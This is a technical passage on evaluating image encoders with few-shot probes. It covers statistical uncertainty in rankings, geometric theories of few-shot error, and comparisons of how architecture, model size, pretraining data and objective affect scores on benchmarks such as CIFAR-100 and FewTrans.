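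When intervals are wider, fewer comparisons between methods are conclusive. Lafargue and colleagues compared every pair among six combinations of encoder and classifier on each dataset, for 135 comparisons in all. Open intervals, computed from non-overlapping tasks, separated the two methods in 57 comparisons, while paired tests on the same tasks separated them in 94.

The order flipped in one case, on Traffic Signs. Fine-tuned DINO (an earlier relative of DINOv2) was significantly ahead of a nearest-class-mean classifier on CLIP features by closed intervals but significantly behind by the paired test. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a method can win on a particular dataset and lose on the wider population it came from. A simpler explanation is that the two procedures may be measuring different averages, because sampling until the images run out probably changes the mix of classes when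 some have many more images than others. When the sampling changed, average accuracy on Traffic Signs fell by 6 points for CLIP with logistic regression and by 9 for fine-tuned DINO, far more than either interval allows.

The number of evaluation images per task also affects the width of open intervals, because more images make each task's score steadier but leave fewer tasks. In one set of experiments, the intervals were narrowest with one evaluation image per class at 1 shot, about five at 5 shots and about seven at 10 shots, all below the customary 15. In a simulation with 20 or more shots, a single large task gave the narrowest interval.

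An n-shot probe on all 100 CIFAR-100 classes can use the same correction. The training set has 500 images per class, enough for 500 non-overlapping draws at 1 shot but only six at 80 shots. All draws share the same evaluation set, so the researcher also has to include the noise from those images. For each of the N evaluation images, they can subtract the share of draws in which encoder B was right from the share in which encoder A was right. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by √N, is the uncertainty from the evaluation set. Squaring this and the uncertainty from the draws, adding the squares, and taking the square root gives a slightly cautious total.

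### When a tie is more accurate than a rank

FewTrans includes five encoders trained on ImageNet-1k that score between 77.4% and 78.0% after fine-tuning, averaged over its ten datasets. Luo and colleagues treat them as similar because the 0.6-point range is smaller than the stated margin of ±1.1, but that is the typical margin for one dataset. By the benchmark's figures, the average of ten should have a margin of only about ±0.34, so a range smaller than ±1.1 doesn't prove that the encoders perform equally well.

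A better reason to call the five models tied is that their order depends on the dataset. iBOT, the highest of the five, beats MAE, the lowest, on seven datasets by up to 4.4 points and loses on three by up to 2.7. If we treat the ten datasets as a sample of the tasks a user might face, the average gap is 0.6 ± 1.6 points, and another ten datasets could easily reverse it. The five are not tied on CIFAR-100 alone, where iBOT scores 89.6% and EsViT 84.7%, each with a margin of error below one point.

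Ranks exaggerate small gaps in accuracy most when many models are compared. Suppose the true accuracies of 491 encoders follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points (again an invented figure). Near the middle there are about 39 encoders per point of accuracy, so a margin of ±0.9 covers about 70 of them. An encoder listed at rank 245 could plausibly belong between about 210 and 280. The 491 encoders also form 120,295 pairs, and if all the encoders were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 6,000 significant differences.

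Grouping encoders by overlapping margins can be inconsistent, because A can tie with B and B with C while A clearly beats C. Resampling avoids this. The researcher repeatedly samples the few-shot draws and evaluation images with replacement, re-ranks all the encoders each time, and reports the range of ranks that covers 95% of the repeats. An encoder with a range of 1 to 2 is reliably near the top, while one with a range of 210 to 280 should be reported as part of a group.

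## Why the ranking changes with the number of shots

The ranking of two encoders can reverse between 1 shot and 80 shots even if neither score contains any noise. Whitney and colleagues showed that such reversals happen, and the geometry of the features explains them. With few labels, accuracy depends largely on how well a handful of images locates each class. As labels are added, the probe locates the classes more accurately, and the remaining errors come from how much the classes overlap.

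### What the score responds to with two classes

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) derived a formula for the error of the nearest-class-mean classifier in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*. They were studying how brains learn a new object from a few examples, and tested the formula on both artificial networks and recordings from monkeys.

The features of a class's images form a cloud of points. The cloud of class a has a centre and a size R_a², which is the average squared distance of its points from that centre. Suppose a classifier chooses between classes a and b after seeing n labelled images of each. Its signal-to-noise ratio on new images of class a is approximately

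SNR_a = ½ × (S + B/n) / √(1/(Dn) + O_b/n + O_a)

- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the two class centres, divided by R_a².
- B, the bias, is R_b²/R_a² − 1. It is zero if the two clouds are the same size.
- D, the dimensionality, is roughly the number of directions in which images of class a vary. If λᵢ is the variance along the cloud's i-th principal direction, then D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². A cloud that varies equally in 50 directions has D = 50, and one that varies almost entirely in a single direction has D close to 1.
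- O_a, the noise-signal overlap, is S times the share of class a's variance that lies along the line between the two centres. O_b is the same quantity for class b, with its variance also measured against R_a².

The error on class a is H(SNR_a), where SNR_a is the signal-to-noise ratio for that class and H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. A ratio of 0 gives 50% error, 1 gives 16% and 2 gives 2.3%.

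The term 1/(Dn) comes from error in the estimated class centres. The average of a few images misses the true centre of the class, and a test image also lies some way from it. When the features of a class vary in few directions, these two deviations often line up by chance, which can put the test image closer to the wrong average. When the features vary in many directions, the deviations are nearly perpendicular and cause fewer errors. More labelled images shrink this term but not O_a, because some images of class a lie so far towards class b that the classifier gets them wrong even with the exact centres.

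Bias matters mainly at very low n. If class a has twice the variance of class b, B is −0.5. With a signal of 0.3, the numerator at 1 shot is −0.2, so the classifier gets most images of class a wrong. At 20 shots the bias contributes only −0.025. Sorscher and colleagues saw this bias in a ResNet-50 that had to tell two flowers apart, prairie gentian and plumbago. It was right on 87% of the images of one flower and 44% of the other.

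They tested the formula on every pair of 1,000 ImageNet classes that the ResNet-50 had not trained on. Average accuracy was 92.0% at 1 shot and 98.6% at 5 shots, and the predicted errors for individual pairs closely matched the measured ones. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) report the same agreement at 1, 2 and 5 shots in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*. A separate group, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), found that a slightly fuller version accurately predicted 5-shot error from human brain scans in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*.

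### Two encoders that swap places

Two hypothetical encoders have the same signal, 0.3. Model A has dimensionality 100 and noise-signal overlap 0.02, and Model B has dimensionality 20 and overlap 0.005. For both, the bias and all other overlaps are zero.

At 1 shot, A's ratio is 0.15/√(0.01 + 0.02) = 0.87 and B's is 0.15/√(0.05 + 0.005) = 0.64. At 20 shots, the ratios are 0.15/√(0.0005 + 0.02) = 1.05 for A and 0.15/√(0.0025 + 0.005) = 1.73 for B. The errors are:

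| Shots | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 26% |
| 2 | 17% | 19% |
| 3 | 16% | 15% |
| 5 | 16% | 11% |
| 20 | 15% | 4% |
| Unlimited | 14% | 2% |

The curves cross where the two denominators are equal. Solving 0.01/n + 0.02 = 0.05/n + 0.005 gives n ≈ 2.7, so A is better at 1 and 2 shots and B is better from 3 shots on.

A gains little from extra labels because overlap already limits it at one shot. The sampling term equals the overlap at n = 1/(D × O_a), which is half a shot for A and 10 shots for B. Kishida, in *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, calls the regime below this n dimension-limited and the regime above it overlap-limited. In Kishida's simulations, the error followed the formula in the dimension-limited regime but kept falling below the predicted plateau in the overlap-limited regime, so the formula may be too pessimistic at high n.

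While sampling noise dominates, the ratio is about ½S√(Dn), so doubling the signal raises it as much as quadrupling the dimensionality or the number of labels.

Setting the other overlaps to zero lowers the calculated error for both models. St-Yves and colleagues include a noise-noise overlap, which measures how far the two classes vary in the same directions. If the two clouds have identical shapes, this term equals 1/D and O_b equals O_a. The errors at 1 shot then rise to 27% for A and 33% for B, and at 20 shots they are 16% and 7%. The curves still cross, now between 4 and 5 shots.

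Model A is also an unusual encoder. Its overlap implies that 6.7% of each class's variance lies along the line between the centres. If the class varied equally in 100 directions, no direction could hold more than 1%. A cloud with D = 100 can have one stretched direction holding up to 10% of the variance, so A is possible, but only if the classes happen to differ mostly along that direction. (Li and colleagues give 1/D as an upper limit on the overlap, which would rule A out. That limit holds for evenly spread clouds with a signal below 1, but not in general.)

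St-Yves and colleagues found that, across brain regions and network layers, overlap fell as dimensionality rose (correlation −0.81), and dimensionality fell as signal rose (−0.86). Signal and dimensionality together accounted for 97% of the variation in overlap. If the same holds between encoders, two that swap rank as the number of shots changes would typically be one with widely separated, low-dimensional classes and one with closer classes that vary in more directions. But these correlations compare layers and brain regions, not different pretrained models.

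The formula also describes the nearest-class-mean rule, not logistic regression. On ResNet-50 features, Sorscher and colleagues found that this rule and a maximum-margin linear classifier performed about equally well up to roughly 8 shots. Above that, the maximum-margin classifier did better because it can discount noisy directions. The crossing at 2.7 shots is within the range where the two perform similarly, but the 14% floor for model A is outside it, and a well-fitted linear probe might go below that floor.

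### Measures based on neural collapse

A second line of theory starts from neural collapse, where a trained classifier maps images of the same class to nearly the same point. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021) argues that images from classes the network has never seen also form tight clusters, provided the network was trained on many classes with many images each. A few labelled images are then enough to locate a new cluster.

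They measured tightness with the class-distance normalized variance, or CDNV. For two classes it is

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

where Var is the average squared distance of a class's features from their mean μ. For two classes of equal size this is 1/S, the inverse of the signal. Published values need care because the definition has changed. Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, use one class's variance and drop the factor of 2, which leaves the average over all pairs unchanged. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, add the two variances without halving them, which doubles it.

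The 2022 paper replaced feature assumptions that its authors considered hard to justify. It bounds the few-shot error of the nearest-class-mean classifier in terms of CDNV, but Galanti and colleagues describe such bounds as typically loose. The bounds also rely on the assumption that the new classes come from the same distribution as the training classes, which is plausible when an ImageNet encoder is tested on CIFAR-100 but not when it is tested on handwritten digits.

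With the 2026 definition, the error bound for two classes is roughly (1 + 1/n)V. Models A and B both have V = 2/0.3 = 6.7, so at 20 shots the bound is 700% for each, which is useless as a limit. CDNV also can't be used to distinguish the two models at any n.

The trouble is that CDNV counts variance in every direction, although most directions don't affect the decision between two classes. Luthra and colleagues use the directional CDNV instead, which counts only the variance along the line between the class centres:

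Ṽ = (variance of class a along the line) / (squared distance between the centres)

In the notation above, Ṽ = O_a/S², which is 0.22 for model A and 0.056 for model B. Ranking the models by lowest Ṽ puts B first, which is correct from 3 shots on. The ranking is wrong at 1 and 2 shots because Ṽ leaves out sampling noise, where A has the advantage.

Luthra and colleagues prove that with unlimited labels, the chance of mistaking class a for class b is at most 4Ṽ. The factor of 4 comes from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a variable falls far from its mean given only its variance. No smaller factor works for every distribution. The limits for A and B are 89% and 22%, far above the Gaussian formula's 14% and 2%, because the bound must cover the worst distribution.

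For 10 or more shots, their theorem adds a correction. For two classes of equal size it is

error ≤ 4Ṽ + (√E₁ + √E₂ + √E₃)²

with E₁ = (4V² + V)/n, E₂ = V/n, and E₃ = (Θ + 2(n − 1)V²)/n³, where Θ grows when the features have occasional extreme values. The full CDNV returns here, divided by n. With V = 6.7, model B would need nearly 1,000 images per class before the bound dropped below 50%, which is the error of guessing.

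The theorem gives a tighter bound when classes are well separated. Luthra and colleagues ran nearest-class-mean tests with frozen encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, on random pairs of classes from mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. They averaged over class pairs and draws and repeated this five times. At moderate n the bound fell below 50% and followed the measured error, while the best earlier directional bound stayed above 50%.

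They also trained four self-supervised methods from scratch and tracked both measures. Directional CDNV fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.125, while ordinary CDNV fell only modestly. This is good evidence that self-supervised training reduces the spread within classes mainly along the directions that separate them. But even with unlimited labels, the final values give upper limits on error of between 12.5% and 50% for a single pair of classes.

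The theorem handles several classes by adding up the errors against each rival class, so on CIFAR-100 the bound sums 99 terms and will often exceed 100%. Luthra and colleagues point out that the nearest-class-mean rule is itself a linear classifier, so the best linear probe can't do worse. That guarantee applies to the best probe chosen with full knowledge of the classes, not to a logistic regression fitted on ten images per class.

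### Splitting the error into four parts

Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, approached the same question by measurement. They took 169 self-supervised encoders, 14 of which they had pretrained themselves, and split each one's ImageNet probe error into four parts. The split uses four error rates, each from a less restricted setting than the one before:

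| Error | Encoder | Probe | How they estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | as pretrained | fitted on limited labels | fit on ImageNet's training images, score on its test images |
| R₂ | pretrained on unlimited images | fitted on limited labels | fit on some of the training images, score on the others |
| R₃ | pretrained on unlimited images | fitted on unlimited labels | fit and score on the same training images |
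| R₄ | the best its architecture allows | fitted on unlimited labels | training error of a supervised network with that architecture |

Nobody can pretrain on unlimited images, so Dubois and colleagues approximate this case by fitting and scoring the probe on images that the encoder saw in pretraining. They keep the same encoder and change only the images used for the probe.

R₁ is the sum of four parts, which are the three gaps between neighbouring rows and R₄. R₁ − R₂ is the encoder generalization error, which comes from pretraining on a finite collection. R₂ − R₃ is the probe generalization error, which comes from fitting the probe on a finite number of labels. R₃ − R₄ is the usability error, which remains even with unlimited labels because the encoder hasn't made the classes linearly separable. R₄ is the approximation error of the architecture.

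An encoder that gives every image the same features has a high usability error but no probe generalization error, since its probe does equally badly on training images and new ones. An encoder that gives each image its own feature has a high probe generalization error, since its probe can fit every training label but learns nothing about new images. Dubois and colleagues found that real encoders often trade one of these errors for the other. Approximation and encoder generalization errors were small, and probe generalization has been the largest part of the total error since about 2019.

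The trade-off between usability error and probe generalization error is large enough to reverse a ranking. SwAV learns by sorting images into clusters, and MSN learns by matching a partly hidden image to the whole one. With all the ImageNet labels, a very wide ResNet-50 trained with SwAV scored 76% and a large Vision Transformer trained with MSN scored 74%. At 3 shots, the SwAV model scored 37% and the MSN model 63%. The SwAV model had lower usability error but higher probe generalization error.

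The same thing happened in all five categories into which Dubois and colleagues sorted the models. The best model with all the labels was never the best at 3 shots:

| Category | Best with all labels | Its 3-shot accuracy | Best at 3 shots | Its full-data accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DINO, 74.2% | 35.9% | MoCo-v3, 40.4% | 73.7% |
| Any convolutional network | SwAV, 76.2% | 36.9% | VICRegL, 56.3% | 74.8% |
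| Small Vision Transformer | MUGS, 77.3% | 49.6% | MSN, 60.4% | 76.1% |
| Any Vision Transformer | MUGS, 80.9% | 68.5% | MSN, 69.8% | 79.9% |
| Any model or pretraining data | CLIP, 85.0% | 62.9% | MSN, 69.8% | 79.9% |

The first four categories cover models pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Some rows are weaker evidence than others. Among all the Vision Transformers, the leaders are within about a point of each other at both the fewest and the most shots, so a small change in the procedure could put one model first in both columns. In the last row, MSN has an advantage because it was pretrained, without labels, on the same ImageNet images used to fit the probe. CLIP was pretrained on web images, so its 7-point deficit at 3 shots may not hold on a dataset that is new to both models.

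Dubois and colleagues also tested whether the error parts, estimated with all the labels, predict accuracy when fewer are available. They fitted one two-parameter formula, based on the estimated parts and the number of labelled images, to all 169 models. It explained 94% of the variance in settings left out of the fit, and 96% when they left out a whole family of encoders.

The estimates require the probe's training images to be part of the encoder's pretraining data, so they don't apply directly to CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST or MNIST. A researcher can still compute a rougher version on those datasets. A full-data probe's training error approximates the error that would remain with unlimited labels, and the gap between its training and test error approximates the probe generalization error. The training error then includes any encoder generalization error, because the encoder never saw these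 images.

### Why wider features can hurt at low n

Changing the number of features is one way to move an encoder along this trade-off without retraining it. More features let the probe separate more classes but also let it fit chance patterns in a small support set. Across the 169 encoders, those with more features tended to have lower usability error and higher probe generalization error.

Dubois and colleagues then varied the width within single encoders:

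| Encoder | Features | All labels | 1% of labels | 3 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUGS, small Vision Transformer | 1,536 | 77.3% | 62.9% | 49.6% |
| MUGS, small Vision Transformer | 384 | 77.0% | 66.6% | 57.9% |
| OpenCLIP, huge Vision Transformer | 1,280 | 84.4% | 75.8% | 63.7% |
| OpenCLIP, huge Vision Transformer | 1,024 | 84.3% | 76.5% | 65.5% |

Cutting the MUGS features to a quarter of their original number lowered the probe's score by 0.3 points with all the labels but raised it by 8.3 points at 3 shots. That gain is larger than many gaps between encoders, so a 3-shot ranking that uses 1,536 features for one model and 384 for another partly reflects the choice of layers.

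Sorscher and colleagues found that higher dimensionality helps at low n, but their result concerns a different quantity from the one Dubois and colleagues studied. D in the formula counts the directions in which images of one class vary. For new classes in a trained ResNet-50, it was only about 35, although each feature vector had 2,048 numbers. Dubois and colleagues changed the length of the whole feature vector and found that what matters is how many independent directions it has across all images.

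The effect of removing features also depends on which ones are removed. Sorscher and colleagues show that keeping M features at random divides the signal-to-noise ratio by √(1 + D/M). With D = 35, the ratio falls by about 4% at 384 features and 1% at 1,536, so removing features at random should slightly hurt. But 384 is the width of one block in a small Vision Transformer, and 1,536 is four blocks joined, so the shorter vector probably drops the earlier blocks. In the convolutional networks that Sorscher and colleagues measured, the distance between classes rose sharply only in the last layers, so features from earlier blocks are likely to add more within-class variation than signal. The probe can learn to give these features small weights from 1.3 million labels, but not from three per class.

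The same mechanism could explain why wider feedforward activations helped most models on large datasets but hurt most of them on the small texture dataset in Odonnat and colleagues' tests. Joining layers or using wider activations should therefore count as a change to the test and be checked at the same n as the final comparison.

### Reading the curve over n

Scores at several values of n, together with a full-data probe, can show whether an encoder is limited by sampling noise or by overlap, which a single n-shot score can't. Between 3 shots and all the labels, SwAV gains 39 points and MSN gains 11, which suggests that SwAV's features contain information that a probe can't learn to use from three examples per class. A curve that is still climbing steeply at 80 shots suggests the same. A curve that flattens well below the full-data score suggests a different problem, such as a badly chosen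 penalty, because the probe should have kept improving.

For two-class tests, the formula turns the curve into a straight line. Take each error and find the z for which H(z) equals it. If the classes are about the same size, then

1/z² = 4Ṽ + (4/S²)(1/D + O_b) × (1/n)

When 1/z² is plotted against 1/n, where z is the normal quantile of the accuracy, the points lie on a line. Its intercept determines the error with unlimited labels, and its slope determines how much the error rises when labels are few. Model B's errors at 1 and 5 shots, 26% and 11%, give 1/z² of 2.44 and 0.67. The line through them has an intercept of 0.22 and gives 0.33 at 20 shots, or an error of 4%. Measurements at two low values of n can therefore forecast a change in ranking at higher n. The forecast needs a check at a third value, since averaging over many pairs of classes bends the line and logistic regression departs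 from the formula beyond about 8 shots.

Some bends in an accuracy curve come from the test procedure. If C is fixed in logistic regression, the penalty has less effect as the number of shots grows. The evaluation set may also shrink, as in Sucholutsky and Griffiths's CIFAR-100 tests. If two models' curves cross under logistic regression but not with a classifier based on class averages, the penalty may be the cause, although above 8 shots the crossing may also reflect a real difference between the representations.

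The number of shots at which two encoders' accuracy curves cross is uncertain. If one encoder leads by half a point at 10 shots and trails by half a point at 20, the true curves may cross anywhere in a wide range or not at all. Reporting the gap with its paired confidence interval at each number of shots shows where the ranking is clear.

Averaging accuracy over several shot counts hides changes in the ranking. Averaged over 1 and 20 shots, model A has 17% error and model B has 15%, so B would rank first, although A is the better choice for someone with one labelled image per class.

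## Which differences between models the score picks up

Encoders differ in architecture, size, training data and objective, and some learned by imitating a larger model. Any of these differences can change an n-shot score, and most published encoders differ in several ways at once. On the FewTrans benchmark, DINOv2-base beats a ResNet-50 by 16 points after fine-tuning. But DINOv2-base has a different architecture, more than three times as many parameters and about 100 times as many training images, and it learned without labels, so the gap alone can't show which of these differences mattered.

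### Isolating one factor

Dubois and colleagues tried to isolate single design choices among their 169 self-supervised encoders. Their strictest method, which they call controlled analysis, fits the line

error = α × (design choice) + β_g

Each group g contains encoders that match in every recorded choice except the one under study, and each group gets its own constant β_g. The constant absorbs whatever the group's members share, so only differences within groups affect α. Suppose one group's error is 30% without some component and 27% with it, and another group's error is 40% without it and 38% with it. Then α is −2.5 points, the average of the two changes, and the gap between the groups does not affect it.

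The method works only where such groups exist. They exist for the projection head, a small network on top of the encoder that researchers discard after pretraining. In the controlled analysis, nonlinear heads lowered the usability error (p = 9 × 10⁻¹²).

Dubois and colleagues used two looser methods to study architecture and type of objective. They trained a decision-tree model to predict the error from the recorded choices, then used SHAP values to split each prediction into a contribution from each choice. They also fitted a linear regression that adjusts for confounders they picked by judgement. Neither method can adjust for a factor nobody recorded, and they warn that agreement between the two doesn't establish a cause. The sample may also be biased, because most of the encoders are ones other groups chose to release.

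Sucholutsky and Griffiths looked for patterns in the scores of their 491 models and ranked the patterns by strength of evidence. Distillation had the most support, followed by model size and then pretraining on ImageNet-21k (also called ImageNet-22k). They report the direction of each effect but not how large it is.

### Architecture

Dubois and colleagues found that Vision Transformers have lower probe generalization error than ResNets and no worse usability error, which helps them with both few and many labels. The evidence comes from the SHAP values and the regression (p = 9 × 10⁻⁸), not from the controlled analysis.

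FewTrans includes a more closely matched convolutional network and Transformer, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, which have nearly the same number of parameters and both learned from ImageNet-1k's labels. Luo and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-B averaged 77.9% over the ten datasets and Swin-B 77.6%. On CIFAR-100 the models scored 88.3% and 87.0%. These are fine-tuning scores, so the gap could be larger under a linear probe.

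The ResNet-50 averaged 68.9%, at least 8 points below every other ImageNet-1k encoder in the benchmark. Luo and colleagues attribute this to its older training recipe. It also has about a quarter of the others' parameters, so the result isn't good evidence against convolutional networks.

*LeJEPA* (2025) reports few-shot scores on frozen features, which makes it more relevant to probes. The paper introduces a self-supervised method of the same name, in which an encoder learns to give different views of an image similar features while keeping the features spread evenly in all directions. It compares this with I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of an image. The CIFAR-100 accuracies were:

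| Encoder | Parameters | Pretraining | 1 shot | 10 shots | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA, ViT-L | 304M | ImageNet-1k, 100 epochs | 27.0% | 59.8% | 83.7% |
| LeJEPA, ConvNeXtV2-H | 660M | ImageNet-1k, 100 epochs | 31.5% | 63.3% | 81.3% |
| I-JEPA, ViT-H | 632M | ImageNet-1k, 300 epochs | 30.6% | 66.4% | 86.4% |
| I-JEPA with STOP, ViT-H | 632M | ImageNet-1k, 300 epochs | 35.2% | 70.3% | 87.8% |
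| I-JEPA, ViT-H | 632M | ImageNet-22k, 900 epochs | 34.7% | 75.2% | 90.0% |

The models in the first two rows share an objective, a dataset and a training length. The convolutional network leads by 4.5 points at 1 shot and trails by 2.4 points with all the labels. The Transformers' lower probe generalization error would suggest the opposite. The convolutional network has twice the parameters, so this isn't a clean test of architecture either, but it is a reason not to assume that Transformers always need fewer labels.

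### Size

Image–text models offer some of the best evidence on size, because their developers train several sizes in nearly the same way. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, trained four sizes of Vision Transformer on a collection of 10 billion images with captions. At an input of 256 pixels and with 16-pixel patches, the 10-shot ImageNet accuracies were:

| Size | Parameters | 10-shot accuracy |
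|---|---|---|
| B | 86M | 73.1% |
| L | 303M | 78.8% |
| So400m | 400M | 79.7% |
| g | 1B | 82.1% |

Tschannen and colleagues weighted part of the training objective differently for different model sizes, and they gave the smallest model, B, an extra round of training on examples that a larger model helped select. The extra round probably narrows the gap between B and the larger models.

Patch size and resolution also affect the score. Increasing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowers the B model's score by 6.5 points to 66.6%, a larger change than the gain from B to L. Raising the resolution from 256 to 512 pixels adds 2.1 points for B and 0.8 for L. If a large model with fine patches were compared to a small one with coarse patches, some of the difference in score would come from patch size rather than parameter count.

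Model size was less consistently related to few-shot accuracy among the 491 models. Larger Swin Transformers and deeper ResNet-RS networks had higher accuracy, but deeper plain ResNets did not. The two increases can't be attributed to size alone. ResNet-RS also uses larger input images as the network gets deeper, and of the Swin models the timm library distributed at the time, only the base and large ones were pretrained on ImageNet-22k.

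Dubois and colleagues found that more parameters lower the usability error and leave the probe generalization error about the same. If so, a larger encoder should score higher than a smaller one at every number of shots. Adding features, by contrast, lowers usability error but raises probe generalization error. Larger encoders usually have longer feature vectors, so researchers studying the effect of size should check whether the vectors also grew.

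### Training data

Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe all 491 models as pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Their own list shows that many saw much more. At least 26 names carry tags for extra data, including:

- "in22ft1k" and "in21ft1k", for ImageNet-22k followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k
- "bitm", for the BiT models that learned from ImageNet-21k
- "ig" and "swsl", for models that also used hundreds of millions of Instagram pictures
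- "ns", for Noisy Student, which adds a large set of unlabelled images

Other models, such as BEiT, used extra training data but have no tag for it. All of them later trained on ImageNet-1k's labels, so the description is true only of the last stage of training. Anyone who uses the 491 scores to study architecture or alignment should treat the extra data as a separate variable.

The list also includes six architectures trained both with and without the larger ImageNet: two sizes of ConvNeXt, three of EfficientNetV2 and one ResMLP. The average gap in score within those pairs would be a better estimate of what the extra data adds than patterns across all the models, because each pair shares an architecture.

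Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that ImageNet-21k pretraining raises few-shot accuracy, whereas Dubois and colleagues found that replacing ImageNet-1k with ImageNet-22k worsens both generalization errors, though it can improve usability. Dubois and colleagues probed on ImageNet-1k itself, which favours encoders pretrained only on those images. In Sucholutsky and Griffiths' study of 491 models, the extra data was added to ImageNet-1k, and the test classes came from outside ImageNet-1k.

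The two plain I-JEPA rows in the table show how much the test set matters. The model pretrained on ImageNet-22k scored higher on CIFAR-100 than the one pretrained on ImageNet-1k, by 4.1 points at 1 shot and 8.8 at 10 shots. Its 1-shot accuracy was twice as high on a dataset of flowers (89.7% against 44.7%) but lower on a dataset of cat and dog breeds (30.9% against 53.4%). A likely reason is that about 120 of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, while ImageNet-22k has a much smaller share of dog breeds and far more plants. The 22k model also trained for three times as many epochs, but that is unlikely to explain its lower accuracy on pets.

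On FewTrans, Luo and colleagues conclude that the size of the pretraining dataset matters. The five stronger ImageNet-1k encoders are nearly level on average, with iBOT the highest, and the encoders with more data score higher:

| Encoder | Training images | Average of ten datasets | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iBOT, ViT-B | 1.3M | 78.0% | 89.6% |
| BiT, ResNet-101 | 14M | 79.5% | 85.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 400M | 82.7% | 94.9% |
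| DINOv2, ViT-S | 142M | 82.8% | 89.8% |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 142M | 85.3% | 93.0% |

DINOv2-small is the strongest evidence that pretraining data affects the score. It has a quarter of iBOT's parameters and a closely related objective, but it scores almost 5 points higher on average. The two are level on CIFAR-100, though. BiT was pretrained on ten times as many images as the five ImageNet-1k encoders, but it scores below four of them on CIFAR-100.

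The CLIP row isn't comparable with the others. Its ten scores are identical to those Luo and colleagues report elsewhere for fine-tuning CLIP's image and text encoders together, a method that also uses class names. When they fine-tuned only the image encoder, CLIP averaged 81.0% and got 88.0% on CIFAR-100, which is below iBOT. Like a linear probe, this method doesn't use class names, so its lower scores are a better guide to CLIP's image features.

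The number of training images is also a poor guide to which images were used. Siméoni and colleagues list full-data probes for Web-DINO, a 7-billion-parameter encoder trained with a DINO method on general web images, and for the largest DINOv2, which has about 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on curated images. DINOv2 scored higher on the average of 12 small datasets (92.6% to 90.2%) and on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of plant and animal images (80.7% to 65.3%). Web-DINO scored 1.4 points higher on scenes. iNaturalist 2018 is not on the list of datasets used to select DINOv2's training images, so DINOv2's advantage there can't come from images chosen to match that test, though the plant and animal pictures in ImageNet-22k probably helped.

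### Objective

Dubois and colleagues sorted 28 self-supervised objectives into six types. Objectives that reconstruct the image, such as masked autoencoding, had high usability error, as did those that predict how the image was altered. The evidence is again the regression (p = 3 × 10⁻⁴). Reconstruction requires the features to keep nearly everything about the image but not to make the classes linearly separable. Contrastive objectives compare images through the dot products of their features, which is close to what a linear classifier does.

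Fine-tuning hides most of this difference. MAE, a masked autoencoder, is within 0.6 points of the other four strong ImageNet-1k encoders on FewTrans, where every encoder was fine-tuned. A linear probe would probably put MAE much further behind. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) found that with 5% of ImageNet's labels, about 64 images per class, a small attentive probe on MAE features closed 75% of the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning. With all the labels, it closed 50%. Much of the information the linear probe misses is therefore already in the patch tokens.

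The choice between similar objectives seems to matter less. Dubois and colleagues found that clustering objectives such as DINO and SwAV differ by at most one point in total error, and they advise choosing whichever is easiest to tune. *UR-JEPA* (2026) also found small differences when it replaced one part of LeJEPA's objective. It pretrained both versions on 100 ImageNet classes and fitted full-data probes on five datasets. The new version scored 0.32 points higher on average but 0.85 lower on CIFAR-100. Each score comes from one random seed and from the probe's best epoch on the test images, so gaps this small could easily be noise.

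Few-shot probes can show a larger difference between models than full-data probes do. STOP changes I-JEPA by making the positions of the hidden parts of the image uncertain during training, while keeping the architecture, data and training length the same. This raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 4.6 points at 1 shot, 3.9 at 10 shots and 1.4 with all the labels.

Labels are a larger change to the objective. EsViT trained a Swin-B without labels on the same ImageNet-1k images as the supervised Swin-B, which allows a close comparison on FewTrans:

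| Swin-B trained | CIFAR-100 | Sketches | Quick drawings | Flowers | Aircraft | Fungi | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with labels | 87.0% | 71.5% | 74.2% | 90.9% | 55.4% | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| without labels | 84.7% | 69.7% | 70.8% | 93.6% | 57.7% | 62.9% | 77.7% |

The supervised and self-supervised versions have practically equal average scores, but which one does better depends on the dataset. The supervised version is better on everyday objects and drawings of them, and the self-supervised one is better at telling apart species and aircraft models. This makes sense if training on ImageNet's labels makes a network ignore details that don't separate ImageNet's classes. A test on CIFAR-100 alone would favour the supervised version.

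Nayman, Golbert and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better*, varied the amount of label training directly. They trained self-supervised encoders on ImageNet's labels, updating the encoder only once for every T updates of the classifier on top. T = 1 is ordinary fine-tuning, and a very large T is close to linear probing. For a SwAV encoder, transfer to 14 other datasets was best at T = 3. More frequent updates reduced the diversity of the encoder's weights (how far they point in different directions), and transfer got worse. MoCo-v2, whose weights were initially less diverse, did best with the most label training. The transfer scores used full training sets, so the best T for a few-shot probe could be different.

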